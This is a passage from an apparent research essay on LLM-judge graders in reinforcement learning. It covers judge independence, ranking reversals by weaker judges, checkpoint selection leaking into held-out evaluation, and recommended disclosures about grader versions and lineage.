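Critics can reasonably object that there are too few strong, independent graders to reserve one for evaluation. A company that trains with one leading model and evaluates with another has already used up much of the supply, and a weaker evaluator can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One model answers those 80 correctly and five more, for a true score of 85. A second answers them correctly and 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 85. Dorner and colleagues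 prove that this reversal always happens when yes-or-no questions are marked this way and the evaluated models get right everything the judge does.

One way to separate the graders is to train with a weaker one and save the best for evaluation. In *QUBRIC*, policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model. But Mahmoud and colleagues' policies were much worse after training with GPT-4o-mini, so this approach works only if the weaker grader applies the rubric reliably. When no adequate second grader exists, the money is better spent on human labels.

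The other objection is that a held-out grader becomes a training grader if a team uses it every week to decide which version to keep. Testing on new prompts doesn't prevent this. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses the training judge's scores on held-out prompts as its main check and suggests choosing checkpoints by those scores, which selects for whatever that judge overrates.

Developers can limit the damage by using one grader to choose the final version of a model, then running a second grader once to get the results they report. The self-internalization gap can help them choose a checkpoint without using the second grader. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend deciding in advance which comparisons to report. These steps don't protect a popular benchmark, because its judge influences the choices of every team that tests on it.

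### What researchers disclose

Papers from 2026 differ widely in how they handle these issues. *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges that it has no measurements of how well its judge agrees with people or with other judges. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also takes both its rewards and its evaluation scores from language-model judges, does compare its judge with people. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which model or training stage had produced each one. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). They conclude that the judge can track changes during training but not absolute levels of harm. That limit is sensible, but a single agreement figure for 11 models does not show that the judge was equally accurate before and after training.

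Some checks are less independent than they look. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which trains models to ask clarifying questions, had three judges rescore 50 conversations. The judges agreed on at least 96% of the final verdicts, but two were Qwen models, and agreement on the earlier turns was only 60% to 80%. The paper also tested the policy with a judge from another developer and described all these checks as limited. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, readers can tell that the training and evaluation graders come from the same model family only because the paper names the exact models.

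A report on a trained system should therefore state:

- every grader that supplied rewards, labelled or filtered training data, or chose between versions, with its exact version
- the evaluation grader, its version, and how often the team consulted it before the final test
- the lineage of both, including their developers, the models they started from, the source of their training labels, and any rubric they share
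- the scores that each grader gave to the same answers, before and after training
- the size of any human sample, and which policy wrote the answers in it

If the developer also uses the grader to pick the best of several answers, Landesberg would add how well the grader's scores correlate with quality among answers to the same prompt, and how often the grader picks the best answer.

For How2Everything, the entry on lineage would include the fact that How2Judge and two of the three policies are all Qwen3 models.
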